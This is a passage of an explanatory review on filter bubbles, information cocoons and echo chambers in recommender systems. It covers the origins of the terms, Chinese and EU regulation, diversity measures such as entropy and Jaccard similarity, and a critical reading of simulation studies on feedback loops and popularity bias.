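# Filter bubbles, information cocoons and user conformity in recommender systems: what simulations can and cannot show

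## What the terms mean and how narrowing is measured

A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items for a user based on data about past behaviour. Video apps, online shops, music services and news feeds use it to decide what each person sees next. Since the 1990s critics have warned that this selection narrows the range of news, entertainment and opinion people see. The narrowing has been called a filter bubble, an information cocoon, an echo chamber and a rabbit hole. Researchers disagree about whether it happens, how large it is and what causes it. Some hold the software responsible, some think people narrow their own choices and would do so without the software, and others think people mainly follow one another. Outsiders can rarely experiment on a large platform, so much of the argument relies on simulations, in which invented users choose from lists produced by an invented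 recommender.

### Where the terms come from

Concern about filter bubbles predates recommender systems. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) date it to the 1950s at the latest. Their early examples include the novelist Philip K. Dick's "homeostatic newspaper" and the media researcher Joseph Klapper's description of mass communication as an "agent of reinforcement". In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper fitted to one reader's tastes, and described it as a product that a reader might want. Students at the lab built a working personalised paper called Fishwrap.

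In *Republic.com* (2001), the book that popularised "echo chamber" for the internet, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked what happens to democracy if people go online to hear only from the like-minded. He introduced "information cocoon" in *Infotopia* (2006), and by *Republic.com 2.0* (2009) he was using both terms for people who avoid news and opinions they do not want to hear. Sunstein attributes this to choice, saying in an interview published by Harvard Law School that "freedom of choice can produce self-sorting". He also declined to say that people had become more isolated from diversity, because there is a lot of it.

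Eli Pariser, an internet activist, attributed narrowing to personalization algorithms. Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) described "a unique universe of information for each of us", which firms create by working out who people are, showing them content that suits them, and then refining the match. In Pariser's best-known example, two people searched Google for "BP"; one got investment news and the other got news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar that year with five associates of differing politics and found only minor differences, none of them apparently ideological. Both tests involved a few people and a search engine, so they are weak evidence about modern video feeds.

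Chinese writers use Sunstein's term, "information cocoon", but mostly attribute the cocoon to algorithms, as Pariser did with the filter bubble. In *基于“信息茧房”理论的意识形态话语权研究*, an article on ideology, Gong Lihong (龚莉红, 2019) writes that the cocoon forms when algorithms push content that matches personal interests, and treats it as a threat to mainstream ideology. However, the abstract also describes people as caught in a cocoon they wove themselves. A 2022 Chinese commentary, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, credits the term to Sunstein's *Infotopia* and applies it to recommendation algorithms.

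China's first general regulation of recommenders, in force since March 2022, prompted that commentary. DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), does not contain the word "cocoon". Article 8 bars providers from setting up models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption. Article 10 bars them from using unlawful or harmful keywords as user tags, the labels by which a platform records a person's interests. Article 17 requires them to let users switch recommendation off and delete tags. Article 12 encourages but does not require them to remove duplicate content and scatter similar items through the feed.

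The term "information cocoons" had entered official language by November 2024, when the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies opened a campaign against common algorithm problems, to run until 14 February 2025. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), the agencies asked for mechanisms to prevent such cocoons and prohibited platforms from pushing highly homogenised content that induces addiction. The lawyer Cai Ming (蔡明) goes through the accompanying checklist in a compliance guide, *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. Platforms must let users skip the choice of interest tags, show them the tags in use, and push less of anything they mark "not interested". Platforms must also have measures against cocoons. The two named are de-duplication and scattering, which Article 12 had only encouraged. Cai gives no figure for how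 varied a feed must be, and attributes repetitive recommendation jointly to algorithms, the information environment and user psychology, which leaves the question of cause open.

The terms are still used ambiguously. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, first describes "information bubbles" as algorithm-driven feeds that limit what viewers see, and a few lines later as people's tendency to gravitate towards content that matches their interests. The article reports on new controls, such as an "Explore More" button on the social shopping app Xiaohongshu, and on a regulator's admission that feeds still fell short of public expectations. In September 2026, the science communication researchers Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie (王艳丽, 张利洁, 2026), in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, complained that platforms place these controls deep in their settings menus,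 and that a feed soon narrows again unless the user responds eagerly to the new material. These are their own observations, and they give no usage figures.

European regulators prefer the term "rabbit hole", which since the mid-1990s had been a metaphor for people's own investigations online. In November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over a recommender that, in its view, holds attention with a constant stream of similar videos. ChinaTechNews.com's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate". The case concerns harm to mental health from repeated content about sadness, isolation or body image, not the effects on political opinion that preoccupied Sunstein and Pariser.

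As working definitions, the three main terms differ in the cause they assume. A filter bubble is the narrowed range of content a user receives because an algorithm personalises the selection. In an information cocoon, a person mostly sees content that fits their existing preferences, whether by choice, by algorithm or both. An echo chamber is a social setting in which people mostly hear from others who share their views. A researcher who finds a narrow feed therefore needs evidence that personalisation narrowed it before calling it a filter bubble.

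### Four claims that the terms run together

*算法推荐带来“信息茧房” 视野受限、认知固化 如何“破茧”?*, published on the site of China's state television (央视网), defines the cocoon as long contact with homogeneous information that leads to limited horizons and fixed thinking. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, which summarizes work by the university's researchers, describes users as cut off from diverse information until they are stuck in "a single topic or viewpoint". Each definition combines several claims. Topic and viewpoint, for example, can narrow separately, since someone who watches only chess may hold any view, while someone who reads only one party's account of taxes, schools, war and sport sees many topics from one viewpoint.

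It helps to distinguish what users are shown, what they take in, how they differ from one another, and what they come to think. Exposure means only what users are shown.

| Claim | What a researcher has to compare | How it can be true on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Less varied exposure | The range of items shown to one user, earlier and later | The feed shrinks to the few topics the user was already watching |
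| Less varied consumption | The range of items one user opens, watches or buys | The feed stays broad and the user skips most of it |
| Separation between groups | The overlap between what different groups see or consume | Every group gets a broad mix, each from its own sources |
| Changed opinions | Beliefs, measured separately from clicks, before and after | One persuasive item changes minds in a varied feed |

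Studies of the "filter bubble" have measured things that belong in different rows of this table. Stray and colleagues collected several of these measures. One is the average political slant of the videos YouTube recommends, which concerns exposure. Another is the share of a person's news visits over four weeks that went to sites of the opposite leaning, which concerns consumption. A third, from a theoretical model of opinions on social networks, is the squared gap between a person's expressed opinion and those of the people they are connected to. These measures could move in different directions on the same platform in the same month, even if each was calculated correctly.

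Inferring one row from another requires a separate argument. A click is behaviour, and treating it as proof of what someone likes or believes is an assumption, since people also click on what annoys them. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data is just as risky. If regions with heavy internet use also show more hostility between parties, the hostile people in those regions may be the ones who are seldom online.

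### The feedback loop

Most accounts of narrowing rely on a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape users' choices and those choices train the next recommendations. Understanding this loop requires a rough idea of how the software predicts what users will like.

A standard method is matrix factorisation. Imagine a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, holding a rating or a click wherever a user has met an item. Nearly all of it is blank. The method gives each user a short list of numbers and each item a list of the same length, and predicts liking from how well the two lists match. It multiplies them position by position and adds up the results:

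predicted liking = (user's 1st number × item's 1st number) + (user's 2nd number × item's 2nd number) + …

Suppose a user's list is (0.9, 0.2). A football clip with the list (1.0, 0.1) scores 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, and a cooking clip with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the football clip ranks higher. The program sets these numbers itself. It starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them repeatedly until its predictions come close to the recorded ratings, then uses them to predict the missing ratings. The positions in the lists have no labels, and "football" and "cooking" are human interpretations of them. Larger systems use more elaborate models on the same principle. Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序 平台首次发布可交互的算法科普演示* describes a public demonstration by Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in which visitors watch the software turn users and videos into lists of numbers and calculate a recommendation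 score from them.

Suppose a user's real interest is 60 per cent football and 40 per cent cooking, and the screen has ten places. If the system ranks clips only by predicted liking, and every football clip scores slightly above every cooking clip, football takes all ten places. The user can then choose only football, and the next round of training has ten new facts about football and none about cooking, so the new data can't correct the imbalance. Exposure and consumption have both narrowed, although the user's taste has not changed. The ranking rule caused much of this narrowing, because a system that gave six places to football and four to cooking would have kept both subjects in view. Designers can also add randomness. Douyin's demonstration has a slider for random disturbance, and dragging it changes the list from uniform to mixed.

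The same method can widen what one person sees. The item lists come from everyone's behaviour, so if many football viewers also watch gardening, gardening clips get numbers similar to those of football clips, and the user in the example starts to get gardening recommendations. That user now sees a new subject and resembles the other football viewers more than before. Items with many viewers also provide more data to learn from, which is one source of popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already popular.

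Stray and colleagues describe a longer loop that includes the user's beliefs and preferences. People engage more with some kinds of content than with others, which researchers call selective exposure. The recommender, built at least partly to raise engagement, then shows them more of those kinds. What people see shifts their beliefs and preferences towards it, which makes them even more selective. Pariser described the same process as the "you loop", which can behave "like reverb from an amplifier".

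The algorithm controls only one link in this longer loop, the one from what people engage with to what they are shown. The other two depend on psychology and circumstance, which a designer can influence much less. Stray and colleagues also expect the loop to level off, because many recommenders enforce some variety, people have limited hours, and friends and other media keep supplying material from outside. How far a person moves before it levels off is an empirical question. The three authors judged in 2023 that each link probably exists in some form, that the effects may be small and depend on context, and that studies had measured the links too differently for their results to be combined into evidence of a complete loop.

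They also hold that a limit on what people see matters only if it changes what those people think, including their emotions and preferences. That seems slightly too strict, because a person whose feed never mentions a local election has missed it even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

### Two measures, and how they come apart

Entropy is a common measure of variety for a single user. Sort the items a user sees into categories, let *f* be the share that falls in each, and compute

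H = −Σ *f* log *f*,

with natural logarithms. If everything falls in one category, H is 0. Two equally frequent categories give −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.69, and four give 1.39. Uneven shares lower the figure: a feed that is nine-tenths football and one-tenth cooking has two categories but an entropy of only 0.33. Raising *e* to the power H turns the result into something easier to picture, an equivalent number of equally common categories. That gives 2 for the even pair, 4 for the even four, and about 1.4 for the lopsided feed.

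A fall in this figure over time is within-user narrowing, a decline in the variety of what one user sees or consumes. The formula can be applied to either exposure or consumption, and the results can differ widely. If a user is shown four subjects equally but watches only two of them, in a ratio of nine to one, exposure entropy is 1.39 and consumption entropy is 0.33, so a report that gives only one figure will mislead. Entropy also depends on how the categories are defined. If "politics" is a single category, a feed that drops every opposing voice keeps the same entropy. A user who switches from an even split of football and cooking to an even split of conspiracy theories and crash diets also stays at 0.69.

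Some measures of concentration describe a platform's content rather than its users. Xu Xiang and Long Jing (徐翔, 龙婧, 2024), in *信息平台的内容封闭性传导效应及机制研究*, applied the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to the distribution of content across topics on the Chinese news app Toutiao. They sorted the content into 46 levels of popularity and found that concentration at one level tends to pass to levels of similar popularity. Individual users may still read widely or narrowly from that content.

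For comparisons between users a common choice is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two users share divided by the number of different items they have between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index, J, runs from 0 when two sets have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. Suppose one user sees items *a* and *b*, and another sees *c* and *d*. They share none of the four items, so J = 0/4 = 0. If a recommender then shows each user the other's items, both see all four, and J = 4/4 = 1. If each item is its own category and all appear equally often, each user's entropy also doubles, from 0.69 to 1.39. Each user now sees a wider variety of items, but both see the same ones, which should please a critic who fears isolated individuals and alarm one who fears a uniform culture.

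The reverse can also happen. If both users start with all four items, and one ends up with only *a* and the other with only *b*, each user's entropy falls from 1.39 to 0 and their similarity falls from 1 to 0. If both end up with only *a*, entropy falls by the same amount but similarity stays at 1. Between-user similarity, the degree to which different users see or consume the same things, therefore cannot be calculated from within-user narrowing, and a study that reports only one of them does not establish the other.

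Jaccard similarity ignores frequency, so an item seen once counts as much as an item seen a hundred times. It also depends on how finely items are grouped. If two people watch only football clips all evening but have none in common, their similarity is 0 when measured by clip and 1 when measured by subject.

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared four published simulations of filter bubbles and found that they measured different things. Two mainly measured how one user's items or interests change over time, one the overlap between pairs of users, and one shifts in preference both within users and between men and women. One of the four reported results both within and between users. In that simulation, recommendation held off narrowing within users but made users more alike, as in the four-item example. When Winecoff and colleagues repeated an earlier study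 with a different rule for pairing users, its main result reversed.

### What a simulation is for

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simulated individuals act by set rules and the researcher observes the collective result. A typical simulation of a recommender system has items, users with preferences, a rule for how users choose from a list, and an algorithm that produces the list. The program repeats the cycle of recommendation and choice many times, retraining the algorithm on the simulated choices, and the researcher tracks a measure such as entropy or Jaccard similarity. For decades, a few lines of arithmetic determined what the users chose. Since 2023, some researchers have instead used language-model agents, which are simulated users whose choices and messages come from a large language model given a profile and a memory.

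Such models serve two quite different ends, and Winecoff and colleagues illustrate them with two cases from outside the field.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods places two kinds of agent on a board with some empty squares. An agent moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Each move changes the mix of neighbours at both the old and new locations, so some other agents move in turn. Even when agents would accept being in the minority, with only about a third of their neighbours of their own kind, they tend to sort into large uniform blocks. The model leaves out almost everything about a real city, including rents, schools, jobs and laws, so only the preference could have produced the blocks. This shows that a mild preference is sufficient for strong segregation.

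The other case is a scale model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to find out whether a proposed dam would make the region's water supply more secure. Pumps imitated the flow of water, and the engineers calibrated them with measurements from the bay. Their tests suggested that the dam would not help the supply and would do disastrous ecological damage downstream. The model had to resemble the bay because a wrong current could have led to a wrong answer about the dam. The engineers therefore needed validation much more than Schelling did. Validation is a check that a simulation matches the real system closely enough for its intended use.

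Showing that a mechanism is sufficient is useful because it can refute the claim that another cause is necessary. Schelling's model showed that strong segregation can arise without strong prejudice. It does not show that mild preferences segregated any actual city. Landlords who refuse tenants, banks that refuse loans and differences in income can each produce the same pattern, so an observer cannot identify the cause from the pattern alone. A mechanism may also be sufficient at the strength the modeller chose but far too weak at the strength it has among real people.

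Recommender simulations can produce similar results from different causes. Consumption can narrow because the system shows only its top-ranked items, or because users like a thing more each time they meet it, with the algorithm mainly affecting how fast this happens. A whole population can also converge on the same few items if the model includes conformity. Conformity is a change in someone's choice, rating or opinion towards that of other people, caused by seeing it, and experiments suggest that real people conform in this way. Each of these models can correctly demonstrate a possible cause, but at most one describes what mainly happens on a given platform.

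One way to test whether the ranking caused the narrowing or people were choosing narrowly anyway is to switch personalisation off. Variety should recover if the ranking was the cause and stay low if people's own choices were. China's rules already let users switch personalisation off, but those who do so are self-selected and may have unusually broad tastes, so a fair comparison would have to switch it off for users chosen at random.

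Forecasting what a new button or a changed ranking rule will do to a platform requires something closer to the Bay model. Such a model is harder to build for a platform than for a bay because, as Stray and colleagues point out, users and creators adjust whenever a platform changes its recommender. A model calibrated on last year's behaviour may no longer match how users act.

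## The view that recommendation narrows what people see

Researchers who attribute narrowing to the recommender usually base their argument on simulations that hold users constant. They give simulated users fixed tastes, or no tastes at all, and compare their behaviour under different recommenders or without one. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the recommender. How far the result applies to real platforms depends on what the simulated users can do, particularly whether they can look beyond the recommended list, reject everything on it, or leave.

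### How recommending what others bought concentrates sales

In the mid-2000s many people expected online shops to spread demand across more products. The writer Chris Anderson argued in *The Long Tail* (2006) that recommenders help people move from familiar hits to niche products they don't know. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that some common systems steer people towards the hits instead. They studied collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers bought. Such a filter cannot recommend a product that nobody has bought, however well it would suit someone, and each sale makes a product more likely to be recommended again.

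Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a line of customers who each buy one. Left alone, a customer buys white with probability *p*. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability *r*. While white leads, the chance that the next customer buys it is

*p*(1 − *r*) + *r*,

and while white trails, the chance is *p*(1 − *r*). In the long run white's market share settles at one of these two values. If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.25, white ends with about 93 per cent of sales instead of 90.

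With a more influential recommender, the outcome can depend on luck. If *p* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.5, white ends with 85 per cent of sales if it takes a lasting lead, and 35 per cent if black does. Black wins in about 27 per cent of cases, although customers would choose white 70 per cent of the time without recommendations. At this value of *p*, black can win only if *r* is above about 0.29. Below that, white would still take more than half of new sales while the shop was recommending black, and would soon regain the lead. Recommenders can therefore create unpredictable hits. They can also occasionally make sales more even. If *p* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.25, a lasting lead for black leaves white with 45 per cent of sales and black with 55, which is closer than the original 60 and 40. Averaged over the possible outcomes, however, concentration rises for most values of *p* and *r*.

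Fleder and Hosanagar assume that customers have to buy something. They defend this by pointing to subscription services, where a person has often decided to watch a film but not which one. They also limit the model to two products to keep the algebra manageable, then relax both restrictions in a simulation.

The simulation places 50 consumers and 50 products on a two-dimensional map, and the closer a product is to a consumer, the better it suits them. Each consumer starts out knowing about six products, mostly mainstream ones near the centre and a few near their own position. In each period they buy one product they know or buy nothing, and they prefer buying nothing to buying roughly 90 per cent of the products. A recommendation makes a product permanently known to the consumer and temporarily raises the chance that they buy it, an effect the paper calls salience.

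The simulation ran the market for 200 periods without recommendations and 200 with them, a thousand times for each of two filters. The basic filter recommends the product that similar customers have bought most. The second divides each product's sales among similar customers by its sales to everyone, then recommends the product with the highest result. People in the industry described this correction as common practice. The Gini coefficient of sales runs from 0, when all products sell equally, to nearly 1, when a few products account for almost all sales.

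| Average result | No recommender | Basic filter | Filter that discounts popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

With the second filter, people knew about more products and bought a wider variety, but total sales became more concentrated because people were discovering the same products. This happened in 83 per cent of runs. Fleder and Hosanagar suggest it as one reason why customers praise recommenders for broadening their tastes while sales across the market become more concentrated. With the basic filter, total sales also became more concentrated, but each person bought fewer different products, even though they knew about more.

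Some of this follows from the set-up. Consumers can refuse to buy, but they cannot search for products and they never forget one. Recommendations are therefore their only source of new knowledge, and the number of products they know can only rise. The rise in concentration is less automatic and depends heavily on salience. When recommendations only informed people, the basic filter raised the Gini coefficient by 1.4 per cent and the other filter lowered it by the same amount. Most of the rise in concentration therefore comes from persuasion, and the authors chose its strength. They cite experiments in which recommendations influenced people who already knew every product, but these do not measure how strong the effect is in a shop. They did calibrate the starting point, choosing consumers' sensitivity to distance so that the initial Gini coefficient of 0.72 matched estimates from sales of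 clothing, music and books.

The result also depends on what the recommender replaces and how much consumers want novelty. A list of the top five sellers produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so a shop that replaced such a list with either filter would spread its sales more widely. When the simulated consumers had a very strong dislike of repeating recent purchases, the filter that discounts popularity reduced concentration, while the basic one still increased it.

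Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, looked for the same pattern starting from real purchase histories. They took about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people, sorted them into 1,561 categories, and simulated two more years with seven recommenders, most of which they retrained every month. A setting called the adoption rate determines how often a user picks from the 20 recommended items. Otherwise the user picks from a pool of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent items they have bought before and 20 per cent unfamiliar ones. Simulated users can therefore ignore the recommender, but they can't buy less or leave, because the simulation copies the number of purchases each day from the real record.

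As users went from never using recommendations to always using them, each person's purchases became more evenly spread, and their Gini coefficient fell by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the system. With most systems, diversity across the whole market fell, by up to 28 per cent. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items and made users' purchases 110 per cent more similar. But the loop does not always concentrate purchases. NeuMF, a neural-network version of matrix factorisation and the most accurate system in the test, made users' purchases 33 per cent less similar and left the market about as diverse as before.

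These percentages may overstate the gain for individuals. The coefficient measures how evenly a person's purchases are spread over the items they have bought, so someone who buys only two items, equally often, scores as perfectly diverse. The users also start from a pool containing their own past purchases, which makes their purchases without a recommender look repetitive. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves attribute most of the apparent rise to repeated purchases of a few popular items and call for checks against data from outside the simulation.

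### Training on the system's own output

A recommender system can learn from choices that it helped to cause. A platform records that a user chose an item, but not whether the user liked the item or simply found it at the top of the list. If the next round of training treats every choice as evidence of taste, the system counts some of its own influence as the user's preference. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies this problem, which it calls algorithmic confounding.

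The simulated users have stable preferences. Each item has a fixed value to each user, which the user can judge in advance with only slight error. When choosing, a user multiplies each item's perceived value by a weight of *n*^−0.8, where *n* is the item's position in the list, and takes the item with the highest result. First place has a weight of 1 and tenth place about 0.16, so the tenth item has to seem more than six times as valuable as the first to be chosen over it. The authors took the weights from observed click rates and report that other weights gave the same results.

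The main experiment has 100 users and introduces ten new items at every step. For the first ten steps users see only new items, in random order. A recommender then takes over for 90 steps and retrains after each one on everything recorded so far. Chaney and colleagues compared six systems:

- a popularity ranking, which is the same for everyone
- content filtering, which matches the attributes of items to those a user has liked
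- matrix factorisation
- social filtering, which relies on what a user's connections chose
- a random order
- an "ideal" recommender, which ranks items by their true value to each user

No real platform could build the ideal recommender, because it would need to know what users want before they choose. It serves as a baseline because similarity between users is not in itself evidence of narrowing. Two people who both love jazz should end up with some of the same records, and a good recommender will increase that overlap. The researchers therefore measured how far each system raised the overlap between users above the level under the ideal recommender. They paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the system's own representation of them, and calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets of items the two had consumed.

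When the systems trained only once, halfway through a 100-step run, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. All the systems except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal when they retrained at every step, and the excess grew with each cycle without a matching gain in value to users. Comparing randomly paired users showed a change in the same direction. The popularity ranking made users most alike, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering, while content filtering had the smallest effect. Within each system, users who got the least value tended to be those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes suffer most, because a short list of numbers describes them poorly.

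Comparing training once with training repeatedly gives the strongest evidence in these studies that the feedback loop itself has an effect, because the users and their tastes are the same in both cases. The size and even the direction of the effect are less certain, because the main result of the study that made this comparison reversed for some algorithms when Winecoff and colleagues paired users by their true preferences.

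The study also provides little evidence about whether the range of items each person consumes narrows. Every user consumes exactly one item per step and never repeats one, so after 100 steps everyone has consumed 100 different items, whatever the recommender does. Chaney and colleagues conclude that careless retraining leads users to consume "a more narrow range of items", but they measured overlap between users and the concentration of demand.

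The simulated users cannot refuse, search or leave. The paper argues that this does not affect the comparison. New items appear among the recommended ones in the same way under every system, as a stand-in for what people find elsewhere. A threshold below which users choose nothing would be easy to add and, according to the paper, would not change the results much. Banning repeats prevents a poor recommender from scoring well because of a single favourite. These arguments are a reasonable defence of a ranking of algorithms, since a flaw shared by all six systems may cancel out, but not of an estimate of how large the effect would be among people who can close the app.

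### Popularity bias and minority tastes

The feedback loop can also strengthen popularity bias. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) reports that the loop makes popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so, but the studies it cites for this are simulations.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, give the arithmetic. Suppose a platform's log holds 1,000 ratings of films whose average popularity score is 200, and the recommender suggests films that average 300. If users accept 100 of these suggestions, the new average is

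(1,000 × 200 + 100 × 300) / 1,100 ≈ 209.

The next round of training starts from an average popularity of 209, which rises again if the recommendations exceed it. The paper presents this as a formal demonstration of amplification, but the demonstration assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the data behind them. The paper uses a simulation to examine whether real algorithms behave this way.

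One simulation started from MovieLens 1M, a public set of 1,000,209 ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. It ran three algorithms for 20 rounds each. One recommends what similar users liked, one is a form of matrix factorisation called BPR, and one recommends the most popular films that a user hasn't yet seen. In each round, the program trained on the current data, gave every user a list, selected from it, generated a plausible rating and added the result to the user's profile. All three algorithms recommended more and more popular films as the rounds went on. The rise in popularity was steepest for BPR, which had begun by recommending a relatively broad range of films. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's recommendations also shrank.

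Mansoury and colleagues chose this dataset because it records users' gender and films' genres, which let them examine whose tastes prevail. The 4,331 men supplied about three-quarters of the ratings because they outnumbered the 1,709 women and rated more films each, 174 on average against 144. The researchers calculated each genre's share of every user's profile and measured how far those shares moved. Men's and women's profiles became much more alike under all three algorithms. Women's profiles moved towards the original average of all users, which men's ratings dominated, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also ended up further from their starting point than men's did. The paper reports these trends as curves, so their direction is clearer than their size.

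Mansoury and colleagues specify that the system's record of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. In their simulation, a user's chance of picking a film depends only on its place in the list, falling by a constant proportion with each step down. A woman who dislikes action films is therefore as likely to accept one in first place as a woman who loves them. Users cannot reject a bad recommendation, look elsewhere or stop watching, so their profiles are bound to follow the lists. The experiment shows which way the lists lean when one group supplies most of the data, but not how much of that lean would remain if people skipped films they disliked.

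The authors say they would have preferred to test a live platform but had no access to one, and they suggest trying other rules of choice. The starting data are also a problem. As Chaney and colleagues point out, MovieLens itself recommends films by collaborative filtering, so the ratings used as people's original preferences had already been through a feedback loop.

### When the loop ends in a cocoon

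These models give users little chance to resist what the algorithm recommends. *Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons* (2023), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Jinghua Piao, Jiazhen Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, models users and an algorithm that adapt to each other. Variety falls through similarity-based matching, in which the algorithm offers more of what resembles a user's past choices, and through positive feedback, in which the user's approval strengthens the match. Users can restore variety by giving negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, or by exploring at random.

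The balance between these forces determines which of three states the system reaches: diversification, a partial cocoon or a deep cocoon. The paper uses methods from statistical physics and describes the changes between states as critical transitions, in which a small change in conditions moves the whole system into a different state, as a small drop in temperature freezes water. Fleder and Hosanagar's shop has a simple version of this at *r* = 0.29, where a slightly more persuasive recommender makes a second outcome possible. If platforms behave the same way, a feed could stay varied through many small changes to its algorithm and then narrow sharply after one more.

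Simulated users in this model can reject what they are shown, and random exploration partly stands in for searching. The model defines both rejection and exploration as forces that oppose matching, so the conclusion that they help people escape information cocoons is partly built in. The Tsinghua team supports its choice of forces with platform data, reporting that matching, positive feedback and negative feedback are important factors. It also started its simulations from records of real behaviour.

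Those records come from a video service and Microsoft News. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system* describes them as covering 570 million users, while the university's research feature mentions more than 500 million records. The difference matters because one person can generate hundreds of records. After a year, entropy had fallen to some degree for more than 57 per cent of active users.

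This figure is weaker evidence of severe cocoons than Tsinghua University suggests. If each person's variety rose and fell at random, about half would show a fall after a year, so 57 per cent is only modestly above chance. The size of the typical fall would be more informative. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of people settling into their own preferences. In models by Jiang and colleagues and by Aridor and colleagues, users' own behaviour produces narrowing.

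How much recommendation narrows what people see also depends on the algorithm. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, tested a newer type of system that represents each item as a short sequence of codes and generates recommendations one code at a time, much as a language model generates words. They simulated users with language-model agents, 5,000 choosing office products and 20,000 choosing toys, over 15 cycles of recommendation and retraining. The generative systems generally kept each user's exposure broader than two older systems did, and users became alike more slowly. Coding items by who had bought them produced stronger cocoons than coding them by their descriptions, which suggests that popularity bias can enter through the codes. Every agent had to pick one item from its list in every cycle, even if nothing on it appealed,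 so the comparison between systems is more informative than the amount of narrowing in any of them.

### How much of the feed the algorithm controls

Most of these studies compare a recommender with no recommender, or one algorithm with another. Many real feeds mix recommended posts with posts from accounts the user follows. *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (Wang and Chang, 2026) models a feed in which the algorithm supplies an adjustable proportion of the posts and the user's network supplies the rest. The algorithm estimates users' interests from the topics of posts they have shared. Users share a fixed proportion of what they see, whatever the topic, and cannot search or leave.

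Entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures the variety of what each user shared. The average was 0.57 with no algorithm. It rose to a peak of 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12 per cent of the feed, returned to its starting level at about 35 per cent, and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm supplied everything. A small algorithmic share can increase variety because it brings in topics that a user's network rarely carries. A large share mostly shows users more of what they have already shared. If someone happens to share three posts about defence in a row, the algorithm shows more about defence, and the user then shares more of it. These users have no favourite topics when they decide what to share, so the narrowing comes almost entirely from this feedback loop.

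Wang and Chang fitted the model to 18,076 Twitter users who retweeted members of the US Congress between 2014 and 2018. Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, and they estimate that the algorithm's share rose from zero before then to about 50 per cent by 2018. Although this is well above the 35 per cent mark, they place it within the range where recommendation still increases average variety. The mark presumably depends on other conditions, such as how much people share.

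The observed variety of retweets rose from an average entropy of 0.84 in 2014 to 1.31 in 2018, before rescaling. But the average user also retweeted more, going from 13 retweets a year to 43, and a person who retweets more will cover more topics by chance alone. Wang and Chang estimate that measured entropy falls short of its true value by about (*K* − 1)/2*n* for *K* topics and *n* retweets. With their 21 topics, the shortfall is about 0.77 at 13 retweets and 0.23 at 43. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but the difference of 0.54 is slightly larger than the observed increase of 0.47. The increase in retweeting could therefore account for the rise in entropy even if the algorithm added no variety.

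## The view that people narrow their own choices

Some researchers simulate users whose interests or beliefs change with experience, then remove the recommender or make it pick items at random. If users still narrow their choices, the recommender is not a necessary cause, although it may speed up or slow down the narrowing.

Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, found that even MovieLens users who did not follow the recommendations watched increasingly similar films over time, and that those who followed them narrowed less. Research on YouTube also points to users' own demand. Modellers have offered two explanations. One is that tastes grow stronger with use. The other is that tastes stay the same, but people keep to what they know because they are unsure about the rest.

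### Interests that grow with use

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, take the first approach. The authors, researchers at DeepMind, describe a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. When the system shows the item, the chance of a click is

1 / (1 + *e*^−μ),

which gives 50 per cent at an interest of 0, 73 per cent at 1 and 95 per cent at 3. A click raises μ by a small step δ. If the user sees the item and doesn't click, μ falls by δ. On average, therefore, one showing changes interest by

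δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1).

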